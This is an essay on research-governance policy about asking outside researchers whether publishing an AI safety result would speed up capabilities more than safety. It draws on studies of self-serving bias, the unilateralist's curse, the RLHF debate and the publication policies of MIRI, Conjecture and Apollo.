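# Asking Outside Researchers Whether Publishing a Result Would Speed Up AI Capabilities More Than Safety

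## The decision to publish, and what an outside opinion adds

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and control. Some of their findings also help other people build more powerful systems, so a group with a new result sometimes has to decide whether to publish it, and how widely. The group usually has its own reasons to want to publish, so some groups ask outside researchers how much a release would speed up AI capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it) and how much it would speed up safety.

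Suppose a team works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. While examining a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the team finds a diagnostic, a number computed from the model's internal activity during training that shows when the model has finished learning a given skill. Safety researchers could use it to detect when a model learns an unwanted behaviour, such as misleading its users. A developer could use it to shorten phases of training that have stopped teaching the model anything, and so train the same model with 5% less compute, the processing work that makes up much of the cost of training. The team has drafted a paper and has to decide what to do with it.

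Although the team is invented, interpretability findings do have this double use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, has a section on efficient training. In one study it covers, researchers observed how a model made of many specialised sub-networks routes its inputs among them. The routes start out random and settle into stable patterns as the model begins to generalise beyond its training examples, so a developer can track them to tell when to stop training.

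### How safety work advances capabilities

People who understand how a model works are better placed to improve it, so interpretability research done for another purpose can still make models more capable. This side effect is usually called a capability externality. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways it can happen. Interpretability researchers may accidentally discover a change that makes models more capable, they may publish a finding that gives someone else the idea for such a change, or they may build a tool that shortens the cycle of adjusting and measuring a model, as the 5% diagnostic would.

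In 2023 there were few known cases of interpretability research advancing capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They did know of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability work at the AI company Anthropic had been a core motivation. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum discussion of such influence, knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a leading model, but added that this did not justify publishing everything.

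That record is less reassuring than it looks. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the tools of the time were too crude to help anyone much, including safety researchers, and that usefulness for safety and for capabilities would rise together. The market has since moved in the direction they feared. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire predicted that interpretability would make creating models more precise and efficient, and proposed using the same techniques to give models human values. It offers developers a platform for training and debugging models, advertised under the title *Build AI models the way you write software*. This is decent evidence that developers want such tools, though a vendor's hopes are poor evidence that they work as well as promised.

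Researchers disagree about how closely a result's usefulness for safety is tied to its usefulness for capabilities. One of the opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected was that safety would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who understood models that well could probably also build far more capable ones. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the two are correlated but thought the field should mostly continue its research and publish it. He was interested in whether some lines of research advance capabilities much more than safety. If some do, a rule to always publish or never publish would be wrong in many cases, and someone has to assess each result individually.

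### Irreversibility, and who reads a public paper

Someone has to review a result before a group publishes it, because publication can't be undone. Readers and web archives keep copies, and anyone who remembers the method can rebuild it. A group that withholds a result can still publish it later. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that groups should weigh this asymmetry when deciding under deep uncertainty. They are right, but withholding isn't fully reversible, because safety researchers who would have used the result in the meantime lose that time.

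In computer security, a common compromise is to tell the software's maker about a flaw first and the public later, once there has been time to fix it. Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations that develops shared practices, points out that in AI it is often unclear whom to tell. With the 5% diagnostic there is nothing to fix, because a cheaper way to train models stays cheaper however much warning people get. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a similar argument by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that AI researchers should not adopt the norms of software security wholesale, because whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers depends on the structure of the field.

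A group's own publishing history is also a poor guide to the risk of publishing its next result. Most findings have little effect on safety or capabilities, and Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that a small number of publishing decisions account for most of the impact. A team that has released five minor results without harm has therefore learned very little about the risk of releasing a major one.

A paper that reaches the whole machine learning field reaches mostly people who do not work on safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Its definition of safety is narrow, and the other 93.6% includes work on ethics and reliability, so not all of it is capabilities research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance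 Research* (2025) uses a broader category, safety and reliability, but counts only papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025. It put 438 of 3,140 academic papers (about 14%) and 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (about 20%) in that category. Both studies count what people write, which is only a proxy for who reads.

One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, arguing that a new interpretability paper would add far more to interpretability than to capabilities because so many fewer people worked on interpretability. This argument is good for results that only interpretability researchers can use. It is much weaker for the 5% diagnostic, which a developer could apply without caring how it works.

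### The case for publishing

Scientists normally publish their results, and the reasons for doing so apply with some force to safety research. Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes. Partnership on AI warns that without openness researchers form intellectual bubbles and fall into groupthink, and that others need to reproduce an experiment before anyone should trust it. A diagnostic that works only on the model the team studied would do real damage if safety researchers relied on it, and a small private group may never discover the problem. Researchers also check and explain their work more carefully when they expect strangers to read it.

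Publishing speeds up safety work, because making AI safe probably takes many people combining partial answers, and they can only combine answers they have seen. OpenAI gave this kind of reason in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), where it committed itself to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", and in *Hello World*, the opening post of a blog for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* thought that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they picture interpretability as mostly theory, when it also produces tools that help only the people allowed to use them.

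Newcomers gain the most from publication. A student at a university with no safety group cannot get private drafts through friends, as established researchers often can. Public papers also show people elsewhere in machine learning that safety research exists, and some move into it.

The remaining reasons concern the authors. Academics need publications for jobs and promotion, organisations need them to attract grants and staff, and a researcher without connections has few other ways to get noticed. These interests are legitimate, but they are also why a team's own estimate of the harm deserves some suspicion, even when everyone on the team is honest.

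### Grades of release

The team has options between silence and a press campaign. Hobbhahn and Chan rank the common forms of publication by effort and size of readership. The table follows their order and adds promotion as a final step.

| Form of release | Likely readers | What the authors get |
|---|---|---|
| Private document | A few trusted people, chosen by name | Comments, but no public credit |
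| Post on a specialist safety forum | The public audience with the largest share of safety-minded readers | Discussion, but little academic credit |
| Public preprint | Researchers across the field | Academic recognition |
| Paper at a major conference | A wider and more mixed academic audience | Reputation among academics |
| Conference paper with active promotion | Anyone who follows AI news or social media | Attention, and possibly recruits |

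The order is approximate because a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a conference paper. This happened when academics began sharing Nanda's work after a popular thread about it.

Within any of these forms, the team can vary the timing and the content. Partnership on AI lists delays until safeguards exist, until a date announced in advance, or until an outside event, such as another group nearing the same result. Authors can release the idea, the data, the code and the trained model separately. Code that trains a model on one processor carries less risk than code that runs easily on hundreds, so the team with the diagnostic might describe what it reveals about unwanted behaviour, publish a small demonstration and withhold the version that works in large training runs. Withholding parts of the work can at best delay others from reproducing it. Partnership on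 AI describes a scenario in which a group withholds the wrong parts and a student rebuilds the system from the rest.

A team can delay publication without losing all of the credit. Wasil and colleagues propose that the team put a dated copy of its paper in an encrypted private archive and release it after a set period, or once another team publishes something similar. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing the law to rivals. The team would probably still have to share citations with whoever published first.

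### Who counts as an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer is a researcher who did not work on the result, does not report to those who did, and gains nothing from its release. Such a reviewer is useful mainly because they have no stake in publication, but also because they bring knowledge the team may lack. The team understands its diagnostic better than anyone, but it may not know how developers schedule large training runs or whether several of them already use an equivalent.

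The closest reviewers are other teams in the same organisation. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. Colleagues can start quickly and keep the result inside the organisation. However, they do not fully meet the definition of outside researchers, because they share an employer that may profit from the release. Wasil and colleagues also worry that a board member who knows the leadership wants a paper published will expect retaliation for advising against it.

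Researchers at other organizations, bound by a confidentiality agreement, are further removed from the team. Their promotions don't depend on its managers, but each of them is another person who knows the result. Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of experts from which a coordinator would invite a few suitable reviewers for each case, with strict agreements to reassure companies that nothing would leak to competitors.

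A standing independent board is the arrangement most distant from the research team. It has a fixed membership and its own rules, so the team cannot pick sympathetic judges for a particular paper. One example is the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has up to 25 members and advises the government on biological research that could be used for weapons as well as medicine. The board can ask scientists to remove sensitive details from a paper, but it cannot compel them. Wasil and colleagues do not propose a close equivalent for AI. They would let each company run its own board for now and leave a third-party board for later.

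An outside reviewer can guard against excessive secrecy as well as eagerness to publish. Partnership on AI notes that some incentives push towards secrecy. Refusing to publish is the comfortable choice for a cautious manager, and a company may call a paper dangerous when it mainly wants to keep a commercial advantage. A reviewer with no stake in the decision can say that a result is harmless and should be published.

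This kind of review is easy to confuse with peer review, which asks whether a result is correct, new and interesting. Some conferences now also ask authors about harmful consequences, but reviewers still mainly judge quality, and a flawless paper on the 5% diagnostic would be more useful to developers than a sloppy one. Peer review also often comes too late, because many authors post a preprint before reviewers read the paper.

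Testers who examine a model before its release ask whether the system is safe to offer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes this work as drawing out potentially dangerous abilities, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, and judging how likely the system is to use them. The diagnostic has no abilities of its own to test, and any harm would come through models that other people train later. The Singapore document also warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share, so a team that invents one for testing also has to decide whether to publish it.

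For a group that wants an outside opinion, the work runs in this order:

1. Decide whether the result needs outside review, before any draft circulates.
2. Write the review file: the result, its possible uses, the release options and the questions to answer.
3. Choose the reviewers, and settle confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
4. Have each reviewer estimate separately how much each release option would speed up capabilities and safety.
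5. Turn the answers into a decision about what to release, to whom and when.
6. Record the reasons, and set a date to reconsider anything withheld.

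## Why a group misjudges its own result

An honest, expert research group can still misjudge what publishing its own result would do. It may have a stake in the answer or overrate its work. And when several groups have the same result, the one that publishes is likely to be the one that judged it least dangerous. The best evidence on these errors comes from mock lawsuits, accounting cases, student theses and machine learning conferences. None of it measures how well anyone estimates capability acceleration, which is how much sooner AI systems reach a given level of ability because someone released a result, so applying it to publication decisions takes some inference.

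### Self-serving bias

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge evidence in one's own favour, usually without noticing. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision, and paired each plaintiff with a defendant. Each pair had half an hour to settle, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes they went without settling. Before they began, each student guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, with a reward for guessing close. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the pairs that got no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants, and 35% of the pairs never settled. Since everyone read the same pages and chance decided who played which part, the students' roles are the obvious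 explanation for the gap.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes, step by step, an earlier version of the experiment that varied when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the case. Others read it and made their guesses first, then learned their side just before negotiating. Pairs who had known their side while reading settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this line of work and attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, meaning that people weigh each fact with their side already in mind. A research team is always in the position of the students who knew their side first, as when the team with the 5% diagnostic wanted a publishable finding before it had one.

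The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the timing experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, but they counted the replication as a success. That seems generous, and anyone who uses the timing result should rely only on its direction.

Other experiments support the broader finding and show that people become partial even when little is at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had law students argue a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading, randomly assigning them to represent the government or the defendant. In an anonymous survey afterward, over 50% of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with under 20% of the defendant's advocates. Students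 who had played the judge fell in between. Most of the 391 students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. A researcher who has spent a year on a result has had much longer to become partial to it, but Spamann found no sign that time makes the bias worse. The gap was larger among students who had learned their role half an hour before the argument than among those who had known it for five days.

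Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules left room for doubt. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but by too little to rule out chance. The effect is modest, but the conflict of interest was also weak, because the client was imaginary. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, since the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting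 firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In two further experiments, Moore and his colleagues asked people who were not auditors to advise the buyer or seller of a company, first in a public report and then in a private estimate. The advisers earned more the closer their private estimates came to the view of impartial experts. Those estimates were still biased, which suggests that the advisers believed what they had told their clients. So when a team is deciding whether to publish a result, its sincerity is poor evidence that its estimate is right.

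Warning people about the bias does very little. Spamann reminded half the students in two of the classes that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, and detected no change in their predictions. Babcock and colleagues had earlier told negotiators about the bias, and found that they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Having students list the weaknesses of their own case worked better. Among the 23 pairs in the lawsuit experiment who did this before guessing the award, the average gap fell to $4,676, and 96% settled. With so few pairs the exact figure is unreliable, and some students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. But a team can easily copy the exercise by writing down, before it estimates anything, the strongest argument that its result would speed up capabilities.

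Outsiders also judge differently for reasons that have little to do with interests. Buehler, Griffin and Ross, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it possibly could, they predicted only 49 days. In related experiments, people thought mainly about the steps ahead of them and neglected how long similar tasks had taken before. Observers predicting when someone else would finish made more use of past experience, but they overestimated how long the task would take.

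A team imagining the release of its diagnostic is likely to make the students' mistake. It can picture safety researchers using the method, because that is the plan, but it may never ask what happened to comparable methods after publication. An outside reviewer is more likely to ask, but may be too pessimistic, as the observers were.

### Overvaluing one's own work

Researchers also overrate the quality of their work. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed researchers who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They asked for the probability that the conference would accept each paper, and mentioned in the question that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted only 25.8%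 of submissions.

Authors misjudge their papers' chances partly because conference decisions are hard to predict. Two independent committees each judged the same tenth of the submissions that year and disagreed about 23% of them. But random decisions can't explain why the average estimate was far too high. Rastogi and colleagues scored each estimate by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so a lower score is better. The authors would have done better by answering 25% for every paper, regardless of what they knew about it, which would have scored about 0.19. Those whom the conference had invited to serve as reviewers scored 0.36 on their own papers, and those invited to the more senior job of overseeing reviewers scored 0.33, so expertise in judging other people's papers helped a little at most.

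The survey received only about 27% of the possible answers, and an author who feared that reviewers might see the answer had a reason to exaggerate. But 27% of the answers received were about papers that the conference later accepted, which is close to the overall acceptance rate, so the respondents were not unusually unsuccessful.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank their papers by scientific contribution. When two people had written the same two papers together, they disagreed about which contributed more 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Authors disagreed with the conference's decisions about as often (34%). A team's single answer about the importance of its result may therefore hide a disagreement, so it is worth asking the members separately.

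Authors do know something about their own work. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,342 rankings from authors who had submitted more than one paper to ICML, another leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the papers that authors had ranked first an average of 4.80 and those they had ranked last an average of 4.50. For 42.2% of the authors, the paper they had ranked last scored at least as high as the one they had ranked first. On average, the authors had put the chance of this at 36.6%, so they were much more realistic about comparisons between their own papers than the NeurIPS authors had been about acceptance.

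The rankings also helped correct the reviewers' scores. When an author's ranking contradicted the scores, Su and colleagues averaged the scores that were in the wrong order. If an author ranked a paper with a 7 below a paper with a 4, both became 5.5. The adjusted scores were closer than the original ones to what the paper's other reviewers thought. So it makes sense to ask the team with the diagnostic whether developers would find it more useful than the team's last three papers, even if the team's estimate of the diagnostic's total effect deserves little trust.

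Neither survey asked about harm, and an author could easily misjudge a paper's chances at a conference but still be right about what developers would do with the method. If the habit of overvaluing one's work carries over to judgments of harm, a team that mistakes a minor diagnostic for a breakthrough will overestimate how much it would help both safety and capabilities. That could lead the team either to publish the result or to keep it secret needlessly.

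### The unilateralist's curse

Even if research groups were unbiased and made only random mistakes, letting each one decide alone whether to publish would be risky if several held the same result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether the action would do good. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

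Suppose five groups hold the same result, releasing it would be harmful, and each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes. For n groups with an error rate of p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten groups it is 65%. To bring the chance for five groups down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%, which would be hard for people judging their own work.

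Suppose that releasing the result would do 100 units of net harm, and that each group's estimate misses the truth by a random amount with a standard deviation of 78. A single group then has about a 10% chance of concluding that release would do good. But if five groups make estimates, the most favourable one will, on average, show only about 9 units of harm. The group with the largest error in favour of publishing effectively makes the decision, and it can't tell from its own estimate that it is the outlier.

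The 41% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, but real groups don't, because they read the same papers and go to the same workshops. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be 10%, so the true figure for groups with partly shared opinions is between 10% and 41%. The calculation also assumes that all five have the result. If only one group has it, the curse doesn't apply, though that group can still make its own errors.

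The same structure makes a harmless result more likely to be published. If five groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly withholding it, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. One group's excessive caution therefore matters much more when nobody else is likely to find the result for years than when others are close behind.

One way a group can guard against misjudging its result is to ask, before publishing, why nobody else has published it. If others probably have the result and have kept quiet, their silence is some evidence that they judged it dangerous. Another is to defer to the general view. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that small groups should not act on their own against consensus estimates of risk. He was arguing for more openness, and believed that most people who thought about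 AI safety agreed with him. But a group with a confidential result cannot find out the consensus without telling people what it has found. A few outside reviewers can stand in for that consensus, though how much error they correct depends on how many there are and how independently they think.

### Which way the bias runs

A plaintiff and a defendant who read the same pages about a case err in opposite directions, each in their own favour. A research group's estimate can likewise be biased in either direction, so no single correction works for every group, and readers need to know what the group stands to gain. Where careers and funding depend on papers, the bias is towards judging a result safe to publish. For example, a doctoral student who needs one more paper to graduate will find it easy to believe that developers already have something like the diagnostic.

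Among people who worry about AI, by contrast, a researcher can earn respect by withholding a result. Calling a finding too dangerous to release also implies that it is powerful, and nobody else can check while it is unpublished. A team that has overvalued its work is especially prone to this temptation, because secrecy keeps the result from reviewers who might lower the team's opinion of it. The experiments on lawyers and auditors didn't test people who were rewarded with a reputation for prudence. Still, law students became biased after playing a role in a classroom exercise, and it would be surprising if a role in a community had no such effect.

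Spamann points out that when two interested parties make different predictions from the same evidence, at least one of them must be wrong, but we can't tell which from their disagreement alone.

### The dispute over learning from human feedback

The best-known argument about whether safety research sped up AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they would judge favourably. Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, regarded it as safety research because he thought researchers had to get the basic method working before they could study how it fails and try something better. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

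Looking back, Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called these wild guesses. He kept them low mainly because he thought others would have developed the method anyway once it became commercially important. He also thought that a company could have got nearly the same product by training a model to imitate good conversations, and that early investment uses up easy improvements and so slows later progress.

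Critics put the effect higher. One, who had been arguing with Christiano and others about this since before ChatGPT came out, estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success was due to human feedback. Christiano thought the figure unreasonable, but said he could probably accept it once it was clear that the critic was counting all spending on AI, about $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano thought one to four weeks, and the critic thought eight to sixteen.

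Those figures are for the whole release of ChatGPT, so the critic's sixteen weeks shouldn't be compared with the few days that Christiano assigned to his own work. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what would have happened without the method, which nobody can test. The critic thought that imitation would have produced a chatbot too unreliable to sell, and later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in public and had apparently not had the same training. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since other models without human feedback did not have its faults.

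Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, argued more broadly in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that practical alignment work speeds up AI, because training a chatbot to behave well makes it attractive to customers and investors. He compared this work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, which help make the weapon possible because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He made the same argument about much alignment work in *ASI existential risk* (2025). This is a good argument that the effect exists, but it does not show whether AI sped up by days or months.

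Bias could explain either position. Christiano had spent years on the method, so a small estimate would let him avoid concluding that his safety work did harm. The critic had been warning for two years that human feedback would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and a large estimate would support that warning. Both could also be reasoning honestly from different views of how technology develops, which is what Christiano believed. He tends to think underlying conditions matter more than particular products, and he found the critic's explanations of other technologies implausible for the same reason.

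Christiano considered a related question in the essay on sharing information, where he guessed that the benefits of publishing what language models can do are five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He had encouraged the team whose findings were at issue, and he admitted that it might look suspicious for all his arguments to point the same way. He explained that he had supported the work because he already believed its benefits were much larger than its harms. That is a fair reply, but if people choose projects they believe in, they will usually give a favourable estimate of their own line of research, whether or not they are right.

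## What research organisations' policies say about outside review

Most AI research organisations that have described how they decide what to publish make the final decision themselves. The main exception is Conjecture, a London AI safety company, which published a policy in 2022 that let trusted outsiders stop a release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, promised in 2023 to consult outside experts about its riskiest experiments, but kept the final decision.

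The other organisations have given outsiders no formal role. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making very capable AI systems safe, adopted a policy of withholding most of its results. Anthropic judges each release separately. Timaeus, a small interpretability group, asked other researchers for advice when it launched in 2023. Google DeepMind vets its papers internally, reportedly for commercial reasons.

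| Organisation and year | Starting point for a new result | Who decides on release | Are outsiders asked? | Does their view bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Kept internal | MIRI | Not mentioned | – |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Secret if it might advance capabilities | Every member of the project, then outsiders | Yes, before private work becomes public | Yes, a "strong majority" must approve |
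| Anthropic, 2023 | No fixed rule | Anthropic, with a formal review for hard cases | Not mentioned | – |
| Apollo Research, 2023 | Secret | The director | On high-stakes experiments, and perhaps later on secrecy levels | No |
| Timaeus, 2023 | Judged project by project | Timaeus | For general advice | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 (as reported) | Six-month wait for "strategic" papers | Several members of staff | Not mentioned | – |
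| Apollo Research, 2025 | Highest level of secrecy | Not stated | Not mentioned | – |
| Resolution, 2026 | Open publication, subject to review | Not stated | Not mentioned | – |

In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with a list of proposed safety practices. The experts strongly supported the proposal that companies trying to build human-level AI should review their research internally for potential harms before publishing it. Their mean answer was 1.69 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). But a company could follow that advice with a committee made up entirely of people who want the paper published, so the result is weak evidence about whether outsiders should take part.

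### MIRI's secrecy by default

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) introduced a policy of keeping most results internal unless the institute explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors can't mislead the user. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and Soares thought MIRI should spread safety insights of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, although it can't do so itself. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which example its insights would resemble, so it chose to delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

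This argument is strongest for abstract work whose uses may take years to appear. It is weaker for something like the 5% diagnostic, because anyone who trains models would see its use immediately.

Soares also believed that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside. These are the impressions of people who favoured the policy. They are plausible, but they support privacy only while researchers are still developing their ideas. A group could keep ideas private at that stage and still ask outsiders about publication later.

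The policy had drawbacks, and Soares expected MIRI to face most of them in full. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and attract donors, who could see less of its work. It would also get less scientific feedback from outside. The longer it withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

By the end of 2020 the institute was changing direction. MIRI (2020) reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them their main effort. Most of its other research was also secret by default, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute made public communication and policy its top priority in 2024, after growing more pessimistic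 that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. Ambitious research often fails, so this history doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. But outsiders can't check whether the withheld ideas were dangerous, or whether criticism from other researchers might have improved them.

Some of the people who came to doubt the rules had worked under them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay against this kind of caution, quotes a researcher from a team that had worked with Soares and later concluded that it had been "overly cautious". The team had feared that Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both safety and capabilities. It worried that discussing its work with other safety researchers could spread this way of thinking among them and eventually to OpenAI.

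When challenged to justify this, the researcher gave rough estimates. There was perhaps a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful at all. If it was, it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier, the researcher would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the risk about 7% to 22.5%. The researcher admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. Soares replied that he had only ever thought it possible that his ideas could speed up capabilities, and was far from confident that any of them would work.

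The threefold drop came entirely from the team's opinion of how useful its own ideas were. An outsider might have questioned that figure much earlier, but the team's rules kept it from showing outsiders the ideas.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* goes further and argues that withholding safety research isolates safety researchers from the rest of the field in exchange for a minor slowdown in AI. It leaves readers to estimate the slowdown, so the comparison is incomplete. One commenter defended deciding case by case. If anybody building advanced AI would have to discover an idea anyway, a researcher can keep quiet until someone else publishes it and then discuss it freely. The commenter found these decisions stressful and never expected to learn whether they had been right, which is a good reason not to make them alone.

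In 2025, a critic asked for a fuller account of MIRI's projects and spending. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI explained less of the missing information than the critic supposed. That fear was the reason for MIRI's secrecy policy, the employee said, but not for the lack of complete lists of outputs and budgets.

### Conjecture's outside vote

Conjecture wrote its policy to control infohazards, meaning information that could cause wide harm if it spread, in this case by speeding up AI capabilities. The policy classed each project as secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list could know about a secret project. Conjecture could share a private project with particular groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anyone. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who acted as infohazard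 coordinator, had to justify any refusal.

Leahy and every member of a project had to agree before it could move from secret to private. Making it public required every member to agree again, and the team also needed approval from a "strong majority" of trusted people outside the company. This policy gives outsiders more power than any other in the table.

However, the outsiders could only block a release. They had no vote on whether Conjecture was keeping too much to itself, and they would never see a project that stayed secret. The unanimity rule also made excessive caution more likely, because the most cautious member makes the decision and a larger team is therefore more likely to block a harmless release. This works like the unilateralist's curse in reverse. A reader of the policy noticed that secrets would become harder to release as more people learned them, and suggested a rule that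 tightened more slowly as the group grew.

Conjecture accepted some of this deliberately because it thought a leak could be catastrophic, while unnecessary secrecy would do less serious harm. That is reasonable for a technique that trains models faster, but less so for a safety method that other groups need, because delaying it also does harm.

There is little sign that the panel of outsiders ever existed. The published policy has no list of members, only a note that Conjecture was still approaching people, with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples. All four had already given feedback on the policy. The note was still there at the end of 2023, more than a year later. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, and one reader asked for a public update after six months but noted that the update itself might leak something. The policy is useful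 as a design, but it is not evidence that such a panel works or that Conjecture still follows the rule.

The design also leaves out practical details that a group copying it would need. Conjecture did not define a strong majority, which on a panel of four could mean three votes or all four, and it set no deadline for replies. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs the forum where the policy appeared, warned that consulting outsiders usually takes months when people expect days. They suggested getting each outsider to agree in advance to vote within a month of being asked. This would take almost no effort, and any group that relies on outside reviewers should do it.

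### What became of Apollo's promise

Apollo Research used the same three levels in its 2023 policy. Every new project started as secret, and whoever wanted to share it more widely had to justify doing so. The director, Marius Hobbhahn, decided after talking to the people who had proposed the project and sometimes to a member of the security team. He co-wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, so he had thought carefully about capability externalities, but he also headed a new organisation that needed to show what it could do.

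Apollo said it would consult outside experts in AI and security, for example in governments, in "high-stakes scenarios" to avoid making unilateral decisions. This was one of its rules for experiments that deliberately bring out dangerous abilities in a model, so it concerned whether to run an experiment, and only indirectly whether to publish the results. On publication, Apollo said it might later appoint trusted outsiders to have a say in how secret a project should be.

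Neither passage appears in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo still defaulted to the highest level of secrecy and required a case for lowering it, but no longer said who decides. It described the norms it listed as only some of its norms and linked to the older policy, so it may still consult outsiders, though its current norms don't commit it to asking anyone.

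Apollo's 2025 norms are stricter about its work on other companies' models. Apollo refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. The norms include no equivalent rule for researchers deciding whether to publish their own findings, although their careers may depend on that decision.

### Anthropic, Timaeus and Resolution

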